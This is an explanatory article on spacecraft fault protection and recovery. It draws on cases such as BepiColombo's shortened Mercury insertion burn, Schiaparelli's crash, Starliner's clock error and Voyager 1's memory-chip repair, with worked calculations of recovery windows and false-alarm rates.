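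Accounts differ on what stopped the burn. Clubic's *BepiColombo a écourté son freinage mais orbite autour de Mercure* describes the spacecraft stopping it on its own and then entering safe mode. Head Topics reports that a faulty command interrupted the burn, which triggered safe mode. In the first account, fault protection may have cut off a burn that could have continued, whereas in the second it only responded to the interruption.

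### Why three-quarters of a burn was enough

Most spacecraft approach a planet fast and brake hard, and if the burn is much too short, they fly past. BepiColombo used its electric engines and nine planetary flybys to arrive slowly, and the Sun's gravity helped bring it into orbit, as Universe Today's *After More Than 8 Years and Nine Flybys, Bepi-Colombo is Orbiting Mercury* explains. Engineers call this weak stability capture. Some lunar missions had used it, but ESA's *BepiColombo safely in Mercury orbit despite unexpected challenge* reports that no mission had used it at another planet.

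Budnik told Clubic's readers to think of this capture as fragile, since it holds a spacecraft for several orbits "but only temporarily". The burn was needed to make the orbit stable, and 77% of it was sufficient. BepiColombo ended up circling Mercury every 75 hours instead of every 58. Under Kepler's third law the length of an orbit grows with the two-thirds power of its period, so the new orbit was

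(75 / 58)^(2/3) ≈ 1.19

times as long as the planned one from end to end. Its highest point was about 10,000 kilometres further from Mercury, which Tanco called inconvenient but not terrible.

The plan for the following months also left room to correct errors. The November burn was the first of 16 that would run until March 2027, according to ESA's *Training while flying* (2026). Each burn is short and takes place near the lowest point of the orbit, where the thrusters are most effective. One very long burn would waste propellant because the engines would keep running as the spacecraft climbed away from Mercury. After every burn, Budnik's team routinely measures the actual orbit and calculates the next burn from it. By 23 November ESA had adapted the remaining burns to the new orbit without adding any.

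ESA describes the sequence of burns as designed to withstand unexpected events. In Tangermann's *Distant Spacecraft Near Mercury Hit by Outage Like All Those Banks* (2026), Budnik explains that the spacecraft would not have enough propellant with fewer burns. Both can be true, but then some of the tolerance came from a plan the mission needed anyway. A mission with a fast arrival and one large burn could not easily achieve the same tolerance.

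The tolerance also had limits. Tanco said the team had been "rather lucky" and that the outcome could have been much worse. If the spacecraft had missed orbit, the ground team could have brought it back for another attempt, but doing so might have used too much fuel to reach a useful science orbit. ESA also acknowledged that the 75-hour orbit leaves less margin for further problems.

### A timing error with odds of one in six

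ESA traced the interruption to conventional, non-AI software within two days. CBS News' *Spacecraft overcomes glitch to reach Mercury's orbit after 8-year journey* places the fault in the functions for attitude guidance, which tells the spacecraft where to point, and thruster control. According to Head Topics, ESA explained at a briefing in London on 27 November that a timing mismatch between the two functions had produced an abnormally strong command, which interrupted the burn. ESA later calculated that the chance of this happening had been one in six.

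That is a high risk for a manoeuvre that the mission had spent eight years approaching, and it should have been easier to catch than the Remote Agent's deadlock, which ground tests never triggered. With odds of one in six, 25 independent test runs would show the error at least once with a probability of

1 − (5/6)²⁵ ≈ 0.99

provided that the testbed reproduced the timing in flight. Engineers had in fact included the problem in a range of simulated scenarios, but the team did not use it in its training runs before arrival.

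In those runs, from June to October, simulation officers introduced faults into every major step of the arrival, and in one exercise an anomaly forced controllers to abort a separation and reschedule it. Practising the shortened burn might have helped the team confirm the orbit sooner, but it couldn't have helped anyone restart the thrusters in time. The scenario would therefore have been more valuable for prompting the team to correct the software before November.

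The team first considered a patch, but ESA rejected it for the time being. Tanco explained why at the London briefing, as Crónica's *BepiColombo afronta una fase clave en su misión de exploración de Mercurio* (2026) reports. A patch would need several levels of checking and a restart of the on-board computer, and the two orbiters were due to separate on 9 December. The team decided to work around the fault and reconsider a patch after the separation.

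The Deep Space 1 project made a similar choice when it flew the Remote Agent again with a known bug, but it needed the software for only six more hours. BepiColombo had 15 burns left. If each had the same one in six chance of an interruption, the chance of at least one more would be about 94%. This figure is only illustrative, because the later burns differ from the first and the workaround should lower the odds, but it shows why the team had to act. An interruption would also do less harm from now on, since the spacecraft is already in orbit and the team recalculates after every burn.

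MeteoWeb's *La missione BepiColombo si sdoppia* (2026) reports that manoeuvres since 21 November have brought the spacecraft steadily closer to Mercury and that the separation is still on schedule. Mission control will announce at 21:17 Central European Time on 9 December whether the separation can go ahead. If it can, the two orbiters will carry out stored commands two and a half hours later, and each will have to keep itself safe as soon as they separate.

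### When the protection fails

BepiColombo's operators found the spacecraft powered and transmitting. Nine months earlier, another ESA team had lost a satellite because its fault protection did not bring it to that state.

Proba-3 consists of two satellites in Earth orbit that fly about 150 metres apart and hold their positions to within a millimetre. One of them, the Occulter, blocks out the Sun's disc so that the other, the Coronagraph, can photograph the faint outer atmosphere. On the weekend of 14 February 2026, an anomaly on the Coronagraph set off a chain reaction. The satellite gradually lost its orientation and did not enter safe mode as expected. Its solar panel turned away from the Sun, the battery quickly drained, and the satellite dropped into a minimal "survival mode", according to Dinner, in *Will Proba-3 phone home?*

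Safe mode depends on some of the equipment it is meant to protect. The satellite has to face the Sun to charge its battery, but it needs power for the orientation control that points it there. A fault anywhere in this loop can spread to the rest, and recovery gets harder with each hour. After operators lost contact with the Coronagraph, they had no telemetry for diagnosing the problem and no evidence that their commands were getting through. They looked into steering the Occulter closer to examine the Coronagraph and help restore contact.

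On 19 March, an ESA ground station at Villafranca in Spain received a data packet from the Coronagraph that included voltages and temperatures. Wall (2026) reports in *'A great relief!' Europe's Proba-3 solar-eclipse satellite phones home* that the satellite was by then stable and in safe mode, with its solar panel facing the Sun and charging the battery. After a month of extreme cold, the team let the equipment warm up before trying anything major and began checking for damage.

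A silent satellite near Earth can sometimes regain power without help. The direction of sunlight shifts by about one degree a day as the Earth moves around the Sun, so light may reach a panel that was in shadow a month earlier. Operators therefore have good reason to keep listening. This shift may or may not have helped the Coronagraph, but its recovery required both the team's patience and a battery and radio that still worked after a month in the cold.

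Starfish Space, a company in Washington state, stopped receiving data from its Otter spacecraft during a $15 million NASA mission to inspect dead satellites. Boyle (2026), in *Starfish Space loses contact with its Otter spacecraft, ending satellite inspection mission*, attributes the loss of contact to a glitch in the fault protection system. Aviation Week's *NASA-Backed Starfish Space Mission Loses Contact With Otter Spacecraft* calls the loss unrecoverable. By 3 November the mission was over with some objectives unmet, and Starfish and NASA were looking for ways to complete them on other flights.

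An anomaly elsewhere on the Coronagraph kept its protection from working, while on Otter the fault was in the protection system itself. Such a system can control the power supply, the radio and the computer because it may need to reset or replace any of them, so an error in it can disable the equipment that operators would use to correct the error. Adding monitors and responses can cover more faults, but it also adds code that can control this equipment, and much of that code runs for the first time in an emergency.

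### Designing fault management from a model

Engineers try to find such weaknesses before launch with two kinds of analysis. A failure modes and effects analysis lists the ways each part can fail and what each failure would do to the rest of the spacecraft. A fault tree starts from a loss, such as a satellite going silent, and works back through the combinations of faults that could cause it. Both take a lot of manual work and go out of date when the design changes.

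NASA has tried generating failure analyses automatically for HelioSwarm, a planned mission with one hub spacecraft and eight small satellites that communicate with Earth through it. Engineers increasingly describe a spacecraft in a single computer model of its parts, functions and connections, a practice known as model-based systems engineering. NASA's *Integrating Model-Based Systems Engineering and Fault Management to Enable Autonomous Space Missions* (2026) reports that a team used HelioSwarm's early design information to produce a failure modes and effects analysis and fault trees. If the design changes, engineers can update the model and generate the analyses again.

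A small invented example shows what the connections add. Suppose that contact with one small satellite requires the hub's radio, which has a 1% chance of failing, and at least one of the satellite's own two radios, which each have a 5% chance. If all three fail independently, the chance of losing contact is

1 − 0.99 × (1 − 0.05²) ≈ 0.012

or about 1.2%. Now suppose that both of the satellite's radios draw on one power supply with a 2% chance of failing. The chance of losing contact rises to about 3.2%, and the second radio is much less of a backup than it seemed. An engineer working from a list of radios could miss this. Software that traces every connection in the model will find it, as long as someone has put the power supply in.

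Planning fault management early matters because it depends on design decisions that are expensive to reverse. Before the satellite is built, a designer can give the second radio its own power supply. If the radios are built to share one, a programmer may only be able to write a response that copes with the shared supply, which adds to the code that has to work in an emergency. Fitz's research for NASA examined the relationship between architecture and fault management, and found approaches so varied that the people who check the software have to adapt their methods to each.

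A model can also support diagnosis during a mission. *Towards a Fault Management Analysis Tool for Model Centric Systems Engineering* describes software that extracts a diagnostic model from a spacecraft's design model. Like Livingstone on Deep Space 1, such a model can reveal a fault even when no single reading has crossed a limit. The demonstration used a simplified heat-recovery system and the HelioSwarm analysis used an early design, so neither method has yet been tested on a fault in flight. BepiColombo's error would also be hard for either method to detect. The connection between guidance and thruster control was part of the design, so a model could have revealed the problem only if it included the timing of the messages between them.

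## Noticing a fault in time: telemetry, contact gaps and signal delay

BepiColombo's ground team could not have restarted the thrusters in time, however fast it worked. People on Earth can rescue a spacecraft only if a chain of delays fits inside the recovery window:

contact gap + downlink delay + noticing + diagnosis + decision + uplink delay + time for the command to work < recovery window

The contact gap is the wait until a ground station can next receive the spacecraft's signal. Better displays, more training and more antenna time can shorten several of these delays, but not the signal delay, which depends only on distance.

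### Fifteen minutes out of thirty-seven

Take an invented spacecraft that has to fire its engine for 37 minutes to enter orbit around a planet 200 million kilometres from Earth. A fault stops the engine in the first second, and a restart command can save the manoeuvre only if it takes effect before the 37 minutes are over. Light travels about 300,000 kilometres a second, so a signal takes

200,000,000 / 300,000 ≈ 667 seconds

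or about 11 minutes each way. Even with continuous contact, this leaves

37 − 11.1 − 11.1 ≈ 15 minutes

for the ground team to notice the failure, work out what happened, choose a response and send it, and for the engine to start again.

A later fault leaves less time. If the engine stops ten minutes into the burn, the team has about five minutes to respond, and if it stops after the fifteenth minute, no command can arrive before the burn ends. The ground team therefore cannot correct a fault that occurs in about the last 60% of the burn. At 333 million kilometres, the signal's round trip alone would take the full 37 minutes of the burn, and Mars is sometimes farther away than that.

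Operators also cannot always count on continuous contact. When BepiColombo dropped its propulsion module on 3 September 2026, also at 200 million kilometres, the team expected the separation at 14:00 and saw a change in the radio frequency at 14:20. The team did not get a proper signal until 15:49, because the spacecraft first had to turn and reconfigure itself, according to ESA's *BepiColombo begins Mercury arrival with MTM separation success* (2026).

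Operators can save time by working out the diagnosis and response in advance. If engineers have already written and tested a restart command, and a controller can tell from one reading when to send it, fifteen minutes may be plenty. But this only works for faults that somebody foresaw. The Remote Agent's developers needed most of a working day to explain its stall, even though they had written the software.

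### Limits, trends, missing events and silence

Computers on the ground check readings against limits, much as on-board monitors do, and alert a controller to any breach. This works well when a fault causes a large, rapid change in one reading, but it catches slow changes late. If a battery warms by half a degree a day, it will take 20 days to reach a limit ten degrees away, whereas an engineer who plots the readings may see the trend in the first week.

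A clear trend can give operators months of warning. NASA's two Voyager probes, launched in 1977, each lose about 4 watts of power a year as their plutonium decays. The team worked out that it would have to turn off another instrument on Voyager 1 as early as summer 2027. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause* describes how the team postponed this in September 2026 by switching from three devices to lower-power ones.

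Operators can also notice that an expected event has not happened, as Deep Space 1's team did when the Remote Agent stalled, but they can't react before the event is due.

Operators can easily notice that a spacecraft has gone silent but struggle to work out why. NASA's MAVEN orbiter was working normally when it passed behind Mars on 6 December 2025. It was out of contact for 20 to 30 minutes, and when it should have reappeared, the Deep Space Network detected no signal. Engineers sent commands blind to restart its computer, but nothing worked, and NASA gave up the spacecraft about six months later, according to CBS News' *NASA declares end of mission for long-lasting Mars orbiter*. Engineers reanalysed the antenna recordings and found fragments of data showing that MAVEN was rotating 2.7 times a minute. Whatever went wrong had started during the contact gap, so they had no telemetry from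 when it began.

A spacecraft that seems silent may also still be transmitting. In October 2024, Voyager 1's ground team switched on a heater, which triggered the spacecraft's fault protection. To save power, it changed the main radio signal and then switched to a weaker backup transmitter last used in 1981, so the antennas on Earth were tuned to the wrong signal. The team guessed that fault protection was responsible and found the faint backup signal on 22 October, six days after sending the heater command, according to ZME Science's *Voyager 1 forced to turn to vintage transmitter to call home*.

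### Normal readings from a wrong calculation

Telemetry mostly reports what the on-board software has measured or calculated. If the software starts from a wrong value, it can carry out every later step correctly and report that each one went well. For example, a spacecraft whose clock was an hour fast would switch its heaters, turn its antenna and start its camera at the times in its schedule, and its log would show no errors. Every activity would be an hour early, but a controller could discover this only by comparing the log with a clock on Earth.

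Operators therefore look for evidence that does not pass through the same software. In 2022, Voyager 1 sent invalid data about its orientation, but its radio signal had not weakened, which correctly suggested that the antenna was still pointing at Earth, according to I-Connect007's *Engineers Investigating NASA’s Voyager 1 Telemetry Data*. Comparing signal strength with telemetry can also reveal the more dangerous case where the telemetry looks fine but the signal is fading.

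### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a program checks a spacecraft's telemetry once an hour, and a fault is present in one hour out of every thousand. The program raises an alarm in 90% of the hours with a fault and in 1% of the healthy ones. Over 100,000 hours it produces

100 × 0.90 = 90 true alarms

99,900 × 0.01 = 999 false alarms

so the share of alarms that are real is

90 / (90 + 999) ≈ 0.08

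The program is right in 99% of hours, yet only about one alarm in twelve is real, because faults are rare (the base rate is low). Engineers could make the program stricter, so that it raises false alarms in 0.05% of healthy hours but catches 60% of the faults. More than half of its alarms would then be real, but it would miss 40 faults instead of 10.

Each false alarm takes time to investigate and can interrupt a mission. In 2024, a cargo craft on its way to the ISS cancelled an engine burn when an on-board check found a calculated value outside its limit. The Space Review reports that engineers at Northrop Grumman, which built the craft, concluded that nothing was wrong with the hardware. They reworked the approach and kept the planned arrival time.

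Machine learning might improve on fixed limits because it can detect unusual combinations of readings that are each within range. ESA has released a benchmark for testing this on real telemetry. According to *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry on Edge Devices* (2026), it covers two missions, about 17.5 years and 176 channels of data. Of the 844 labelled events, 148 count as anomalies, or about one every six weeks.

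Results on this benchmark vary widely. *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (2026) compared several methods on small groups of channels. One method, which draws a statistical boundary around normal readings, found 46% of the anomalies in the first mission, but only 0.2% of its detections were correct, so an operator would have had to check about 500 detections to find one real problem. Neural networks trained on labelled anomalies performed better overall.

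A new spacecraft has no labelled anomalies to learn from. Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding*, therefore built a detector that needs none. It retrains every month on the telemetry so far, adjusts its own alarm threshold and can start work in a mission's second month. It reached an F0.5 score of about 0.70 on both missions. This score combines precision (P), the share of detections that are correct, with recall (R), the share of anomalies found, and gives more weight to precision:

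F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

A detector can score 0.70 with 70% precision and 70% recall, or with 80% precision and 47% recall, in which case it misses more than half of the anomalies. Even so, a score of 0.70 is a big improvement on a method whose detections are almost all wrong, and it makes such detectors plausible as an additional check alongside human operators.

Benchmark scores can also fail to reflect how late an alarm comes. In ESA's anomaly detection competition, a detection counts as correct if it overlaps with a real anomaly on any channel, according to *A Hierarchical Ensemble Pipeline for Anomaly Detection in ESA Satellite Telemetry* (2026). Under that rule, an alarm in the last minute of a ten-hour anomaly counts as much as one in the first, though the delay could determine whether operators can save the spacecraft.

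Rare faults are harder for people to catch too. In *Level of Automation and Failure Frequency Effects on Simulated Lunar Lander Performance*, Marquez and Ramirez had ten pilots fly simulated Moon landings in which a thruster or the radar might fail. Five pilots met a failure in 75% of their runs and the other five in 25%. The first group was better at detecting failures and telling them apart, whether flying by hand or watching an automatic landing. The study was small, but even its lower failure rate was far higher than that of real flights.

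### Starliner: a wrong clock and a poor radio link

Boeing's Starliner capsule made its first orbital flight on 20 December 2019, without a crew, and was meant to dock with the ISS. It should have copied the time from its rocket during the last part of the countdown, when the rocket sets the correct launch time. According to NASA's account of the investigation, a coding error in the capsule's conventional software made it copy the time too early, so its clock was wrong by about 11 hours.

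As planned, the rocket released Starliner on a path that would have brought it back down, so the capsule had to fire its engines 31 minutes after launch to reach orbit. Because its clock was wrong, it skipped this burn. It then fired its small thrusters repeatedly to hold the precise orientation that the burn would have required, which used up propellant quickly. Controllers realised what was wrong and sent commands for a burn in a backup window about eight minutes after the planned one, according to NASASpaceflight (2019).

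A signal to a capsule near Earth takes a fraction of a second, so the controllers should have had nearly all of those eight minutes, but they struggled to get commands through. The first explanation was a known, brief gap in satellite coverage. Aviation Week's *Boeing Starliner Lands After Abbreviated Flight Test* reported that the capsule was facing the wrong way to pick up the signals. Investigators later identified radio interference as the technical cause. *NASA completes investigation on flawed Boeing Starliner capsule test flight* says that Starliner's receiver let in too wide a band of frequencies and that Boeing added a filter to narrow it. A planner who had allowed only for the known gap would have overestimated the time available for a rescue.

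By the time Starliner was in a stable orbit, it had used 25% more propellant than planned and could no longer reach the station. The unusually long thruster firing also set off overheating warnings. NASASpaceflight (2020) reports that the team shut the thrusters down as a precaution, decided that the warnings were false, and brought all but one thruster back into service.

Boeing had missed the clock error because it tested the flight in separate pieces. The launch test ended when the capsule left the rocket, and another test started after that. A single test from the countdown through the burn would have shown that the clock was wrong, but Boeing didn't run one.

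The error prompted the team to check the software for the rest of the flight, and they found a second mistake before re-entry. Shortly before landing, Starliner drops its service module, which carries most of its thrusters. The module then fires some of them to move away from the capsule. This requires a different table of which command opens which valve, but the software used the same table before and after separation. Boeing managers explained in *Boeing's 2nd Starliner software glitch could have led to an in-space collision* that the module could have bumped into the capsule and made it tumble or damaged its heat shield.

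Engineers found this error by rerunning a ground test on hardware that had the correct table. The original test had used a substitute from other Boeing programmes, because the right hardware was away for an engine test. They corrected the code, checked it in the laboratory and sent it to the spacecraft, and Starliner landed safely on 22 December.

Telemetry could not have revealed the second error before separation, because the faulty code had not run yet. Once it ran, the two modules might have collided before anyone could respond. The team succeeded because it searched for the fault before it could do any harm. Axios' *Boeing's troubled Starliner mission could have been much worse* (2020) reports that NASA concluded the ground team had prevented the loss of the vehicle in both cases. The first rescue saved the capsule but not the docking, while the second came early enough to prevent any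 damage.

### Schiaparelli: a landing that was over in minutes

ESA's Schiaparelli lander reached Mars on 19 October 2016. It carried conventional control software, and no one could intervene during its six-minute descent. *EXOMARS 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the report of ESA's inquiry, reconstructs what happened almost second by second.

The parachute opened at 14:45:23 UTC and made the lander swing so fast that its rotation sensor reached the top of its range. The sensor signalled this for longer than the designers expected. During that time, the software treated the lander as turning steadily at the maximum rate, when it was swinging back and forth. The software added up this false rotation and calculated an orientation that was wrong by about 165 degrees, as if the lander were almost upside down.

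The wrong orientation had no effect at first. The lander dropped its front heat shield on schedule at 14:46:03, and the radar came on at 14:46:19. The radar measured the distance to the ground correctly, with no sign of a malfunction. To turn this distance into an altitude, the software multiplied it by the cosine of the angle between the radar beam and the vertical. With an angle of 165 degrees, a distance of 4 kilometres would become

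4 × cos 165° ≈ −3.9 kilometres

which is far below the surface of Mars.

The software detected that the radar and the rotation sensor disagreed. Its designers had considered only a radar fault and had reasoned that the lander could not land without the radar, so after five seconds of disagreement the software accepted the radar data and kept the wrong orientation. The negative altitude met the condition for releasing the parachute, and the software released it at 14:46:49. The thrusters fired for 3 seconds instead of 30, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* (2017), and the lander fell from about 3.7 kilometres. It hit the ground at 14:47:28, at about 540 kilometres an hour.

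The recovery window lasted about 86 seconds, from the opening of the parachute to its release. The Planetary Society's *ExoMars update* had noted before the landing that a signal would take 9 minutes and 45 seconds to reach Earth. A round trip would take more than thirteen times as long as the window. Schiaparelli crashed and broke apart more than seven and a half minutes before the first radio signal from the parachute's opening reached Earth.

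A person watching live would probably have questioned a negative altitude at once, and a simple check on board could have caught it too. The inquiry recommended that the software reject any altitude below zero, or one that jumps from 3.7 kilometres to a negative value within a second. It also believed the lander might still have touched down safely if the software had used the radar to correct its orientation. Rejecting the bad value would not have been enough without a backup like this.

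Some faults may develop too fast for even the system itself to catch. NASA's handbook for software engineers acknowledges that a system cannot always detect or isolate a catastrophic fault in time. Schiaparelli's telemetry could not save the lander, but the orbiter that had carried it to Mars recorded the descent, and engineers used the recordings to find the causes of the failure and recommend changes for the next ExoMars mission.

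### Voyager 1: a two-day wait for every reply

Voyager 1 was almost one light-day from Earth in October 2026, so a command and its reply took nearly two days. The Deep Space Network failed to detect the spacecraft's signal at a scheduled contact on 18 October and again 24 hours later. The signal came back on 20 October, before the team had sent any commands to deal with the problem.

NASA JPL has so far found that one group of thrusters went offline and the backup group took over. Fault protection makes this switch automatically if it detects a problem with the thrusters in use, then puts the spacecraft in safe mode. Engineers do not yet know what triggered the switch or exactly why the signal disappeared, and the mission manager said they had never seen the spacecraft do anything like it.

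An instant response from Earth would not have restored contact with Voyager 1 any sooner. A command sent as soon as the first contact was missed on 18 October would have taken about 24 hours to arrive. The signal that reached Earth on 20 October had left the spacecraft about 24 hours earlier, so Voyager 1 was already transmitting properly by the time the command could have arrived.

Operators may still be able to rescue a very distant spacecraft if it stays stable and keeps its antenna pointed at Earth. Under those conditions, Voyager 1's team can exchange messages with it for weeks. Schiaparelli was about 150 times closer to Earth, but there were only seconds to correct its fault. If Voyager 1's antenna turned away, the team would have no telemetry and might be unable to get a command through, so the mission depends on fault protection to keep the antenna pointed.

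On 14 November, an antenna in Canberra received Voyager 1's carrier signal, the radio wave that normally carries its data, but the signal contained no data. Its arrival shows that the transmitter works and that the computer controlling orientation is keeping the spacecraft's antenna pointed at Earth, according to IBTimes UK's *NASA's Voyager 1 Hits Historic One Light-Day Milestone*. NASA suspects a separate computer that collects and formats the data, and is investigating a possible link with the October outage. *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the problem was still unsolved on 27 November. The problem resembles a fault from November 2023 that the ground team took until June 2024 to fix.

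## Finding and repairing a fault from the ground

Once a spacecraft is stable, with steady power and a working radio, its operators no longer have to recover it within minutes or hours and can spend weeks preparing one command. Voyager 1's team took five months to get readable data back after a fault in November 2023, and NASA's Curiosity team took almost a year and a half to get the rover's drill working again. The main danger at this stage is that operators make things worse by erasing evidence or by sending a command that cuts off the spacecraft's power or radio link.

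### From symptoms to a tested command

Engineers start by collecting more data while changing as little as possible. Restarting a faulty computer often works, but it can also clear the memory that would explain the fault, so it helps to download that memory first. This requires low-level access, meaning commands that read or change individual memory addresses without relying on the faulty program. Programmers can also prepare for diagnosis before launch by building checks into the software. About one line in 44 of Curiosity's flight software checks that something the programmer assumed is true. Earlier missions switched such checks off after testing, but Curiosity's team left them on, so a failed check normally stops the rover in a safe state before the error spreads far.

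Engineers next list possible causes. Don Platt, an engineer at Florida Tech, explains in Central Florida Public Media's *Rescuing a rescue mission* (2026) that teams draw up a flowchart before launch, showing the most likely causes of a problem and the signs of each. For a fault that nobody foresaw, engineers have to work from design documents, a record of every change to the software and, ideally, a copy of the memory from when it was working properly.

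A good test rules out several causes at once. Suppose there are eight equally likely causes and each test takes 45 hours, the time Voyager 1's team waited for a reply in 2023. Testing the causes one at a time could take seven tests, or about 13 days. If each test can eliminate half of the remaining causes, three tests are enough, taking less than six days.

Diagnosing a fault from a list of possible causes only works if the list includes the true one. Voyager 1's team had considered one set of thrusters dead for about two decades, until an engineer thought of another possible cause that they could fix. When they tried the fix in 2025, the thruster heaters warmed up within 20 minutes, NASA reports. The original conclusion had been reasonable, and the test was risky because a failure could have endangered the spacecraft almost a day before anyone on Earth knew.

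Engineers then try to reproduce the fault on a testbed. If the suspected cause produces the same symptoms there, the diagnosis is probably right. The testbed has to match the spacecraft closely, including any changes made since launch.

A restart is the simplest repair, but it can't fix a broken part or a permanent mistake in the code. A workaround needs another way of doing the same job, such as a spare sensor. A patch needs rewritable memory with enough spare room for the new code, preferably while keeping the old version available. Engineers can sometimes make these repairs without fully explaining the fault. JPL's *Engineers Solve Data Glitch on NASA’s Voyager 1* (2022) reports that the team had repaired the spacecraft's garbled orientation data but was still looking for the root cause. Voyager 1 had been routing the data through a computer that had stopped working years earlier, and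 engineers could tell it to use the right one without knowing why it had switched.

Before the team sends commands to the spacecraft, other engineers review them and ask, among other things, what would happen if only half of them arrived. A checksum, a number calculated from the contents of a file, lets the spacecraft detect a damaged patch before running it. Afterwards the team has to verify that the repair worked, not just that the spacecraft executed the commands. *AI for Science in Space* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pump that runs as commanded while nobody knows how much liquid it delivered.

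### Voyager 1: moving code away from a dead chip

On 14 November 2023, Voyager 1 stopped sending readable data. Its radio signal still reached Earth but carried a repeating pattern of ones and zeros. The spacecraft still received and executed commands, according to NASA's *Engineers Pinpoint Cause of Voyager 1 Issue, Are Working on Solution* (2024). After ruling out other explanations, the team attributed the problem to the flight data subsystem, the computer that packages measurements for transmission. According to *Bruce Waggoner*, Grand Valley State University's announcement of a talk by a JPL manager, the flight team had essentially no view of the spacecraft's condition.

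The Voyager 1 team tried restarting the spacecraft's computer on the weekend of 9 December, without success. A high-energy particle may have flipped a bit in the computer's memory, according to Scientific American's *Voyager 1's Immortal Interstellar Requiem*. Engineers had to consult decades-old documents whose writers had not anticipated such problems, and work out what each new command might do before sending it.

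On 1 March 2024, Voyager 1's engineers sent a command they called a "poke". The reply arrived on 3 March, and part of it looked different from the rest of the unreadable data. An engineer with the Deep Space Network decoded it, and by 10 March the team knew it was a readout of the faulty computer's entire memory. NASA's March update describes the poke as an attempt to get around a corrupted section of the software by making the computer try different sequences. The April update describes it as a request for the readout. If the March account is right, the most useful evidence in the repair came partly by luck.

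The team compared the readout with one from before the fault and found that about 3% of the memory was corrupted. They traced this to a single failed chip. A particle might have hit it, or it might have worn out after 46 years. The failure damaged conventional software stored on the chip. Nobody could repair the chip, so the team decided to move the code elsewhere. No free space was large enough to hold all of it, so they divided it into sections and corrected every reference to the old locations (NASA, 2024).

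Suppose, as an invented example, that the lost code is 300 words long (a word is one unit of memory) and the largest free spaces are 120, 110 and 90 words. The engineers can put 119 words of code in the first space and use its last word for an instruction to jump to the second. The second space holds another 109 words and a jump to the third, which holds the remaining 72. Suppose also that another program used to jump to word 150 of the old code. That word is now 30 words after the start of the second space. If this space begins at address 5000, the engineers have to change the jump's target to 5030. If they don't, the computer will jump to the dead chip and try to run whatever is there.

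The team moved the code for engineering data first, which would let it check the spacecraft's health during the rest of the repair. It sent the commands on 18 April and received readable engineering data on 20 April. Over the following weeks, the team moved the code for science data. NASA announced on 13 June that all four working instruments were returning usable data, according to Live Science's *NASA engineers finally fix Voyager 1 spacecraft* (2024).

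NASA's updates describe three command cycles up to 20 April: the restart, the poke and the first move. At 45 hours each, they took

3 × 45 = 135 hours

or less than six of the 158 days since the fault began. There may have been other commands that NASA did not mention, but 158 days is long enough for 84 such cycles in a row. Most of the time therefore went on thinking and checking, which better documents or a better testbed could shorten even at that distance.

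### LINK: a spacecraft under control with too little fuel

Katalyst Space Technologies, a US company, had to work much faster. It built its LINK spacecraft in nine months under a $30 million NASA contract to rescue the Neil Gehrels Swift Observatory, a gamma-ray telescope whose orbit was decaying. LINK was supposed to grip Swift with robotic arms and raise its orbit with electric thrusters. It launched on 3 July 2026.

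LINK controlled its orientation with small thrusters and three reaction wheels, which turn a spacecraft by spinning faster in the opposite direction. About a week into the mission, a power switch for one of the wheels failed. The team restored stable control by patching the software and changing how it operated the spacecraft, according to NASA (2026). Then a thruster valve stopped responding, LINK began to spin, and another power switch failed, as principal investigator Kieran Wilson explains in Smith's *Swift Rescue Mission May Not Have Succeeded, But No Regrets* (2026).

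Ghonhee Lee, Katalyst's chief executive, says in The Space Review's *Learning from a satellite servicing mission’s failure* (2026) that the wheels themselves were sound. In at least the first failure, heat burned out switches in the power electronics because the flight software, guidance system and hardware interacted in ways that had not occurred in ground tests. Lee called the second failure "slightly different" but gave no details. The July patch may have fixed one cause of wheel loss but not another.

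LINK passed out of range of one ground station as expected and was tumbling when the next one picked it up, the reporter Stephen Clark told Central Florida Public Media. By 28 July it had been spinning for 72 hours at about 9 degrees per second, or a full turn every 40 seconds. Communication was sporadic, but the team could still send commands, unlike the operators of Proba-3's silent Coronagraph.

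With two of the three wheels gone, the team turned to the electric thrusters. These accelerate xenon gas to produce a weak push and were designed to raise orbits over several months. But they can pivot, and a push that passes to one side of a spacecraft's centre of mass will turn it. The team used a series of burns from one thruster to slow LINK's spin to about 4 degrees per second in two days, and to 1.47 by 5 August, or about one turn every four minutes, according to *No-Go for Katalyst’s Reboost of NASA’s Swift Observatory* (2026). On 11 August the team uplinked new control software for flying with the equipment that still worked.

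The rescue used propellant that LINK needed for Swift. Xinhua's *U.S. robotic spacecraft LINK reenters Earth atmosphere* (2026) reports that the team regained partial control with the thrusters and the remaining wheel, but that flying this way used more propellant. According to Lee, too little was left for a "meaningful boost". Whether LINK could grip the telescope was also in doubt. NASA and Katalyst called off the capture on 19 August.

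The recovery-window inequality counts only time, and LINK's team still had some. *Swift Reboost Mission Encounters Setback* puts the point after which a boost would probably be impossible in October, when Swift's orbit would have fallen to 300 kilometres. The mission also had to satisfy a second condition:

propellant used in the rescue + propellant the mission still needs < propellant on board

A team can stabilise its spacecraft and still fail this test, but stopping LINK's spin was worthwhile because Katalyst could then deploy all three robotic arms, fire all three electric thrusters together and bring the spacecraft within 12 to 15 kilometres of Swift. LINK re-entered the atmosphere in late September, after 85 days in orbit. Swift re-entered on 4 November, according to CBS News' *3,200-pound space telescope plunges back to Earth after 22 years in orbit* (2026).

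### Odysseus: a patch written in hours

In February 2024, the Texas company Intuitive Machines had an uncrewed lander, Odysseus, in orbit around the Moon when it learned that the lander's laser rangefinders did not work. The lasers were supposed to measure the lander's height during the descent. Technicians should have enabled them by hand before launch but had not, an error that no command from Earth could correct. The team had only hours to change the lander's software.

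Odysseus happened to be carrying a possible substitute, an experimental NASA sensor called the Navigation Doppler Lidar, which measures distance and speed with laser beams. The team postponed the landing by one orbit, about two hours, and took about an hour and a half to write a patch that fed the sensor's readings to the navigation software. Tim Crain, the company's chief technology officer, said such a change would normally take a month of calculations, cross-checks and repeated simulations.

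Odysseus landed on 22 February. The company at first believed that the patch had worked, but later found that the lander had not used the substitute sensor's data. Chief executive Steve Altemus said that the flight computer could not process the readings in real time. The team had reportedly missed a data flag that tells the navigation software a reading is valid, so the readings would not affect the landing even if the sensor worked perfectly. Odysseus flew roughly the last twelve minutes without a direct measurement of its height, relying on cameras and motion sensors. It came down too fast and drifting sideways, broke a leg and tipped over, though it sent back data for about a week.

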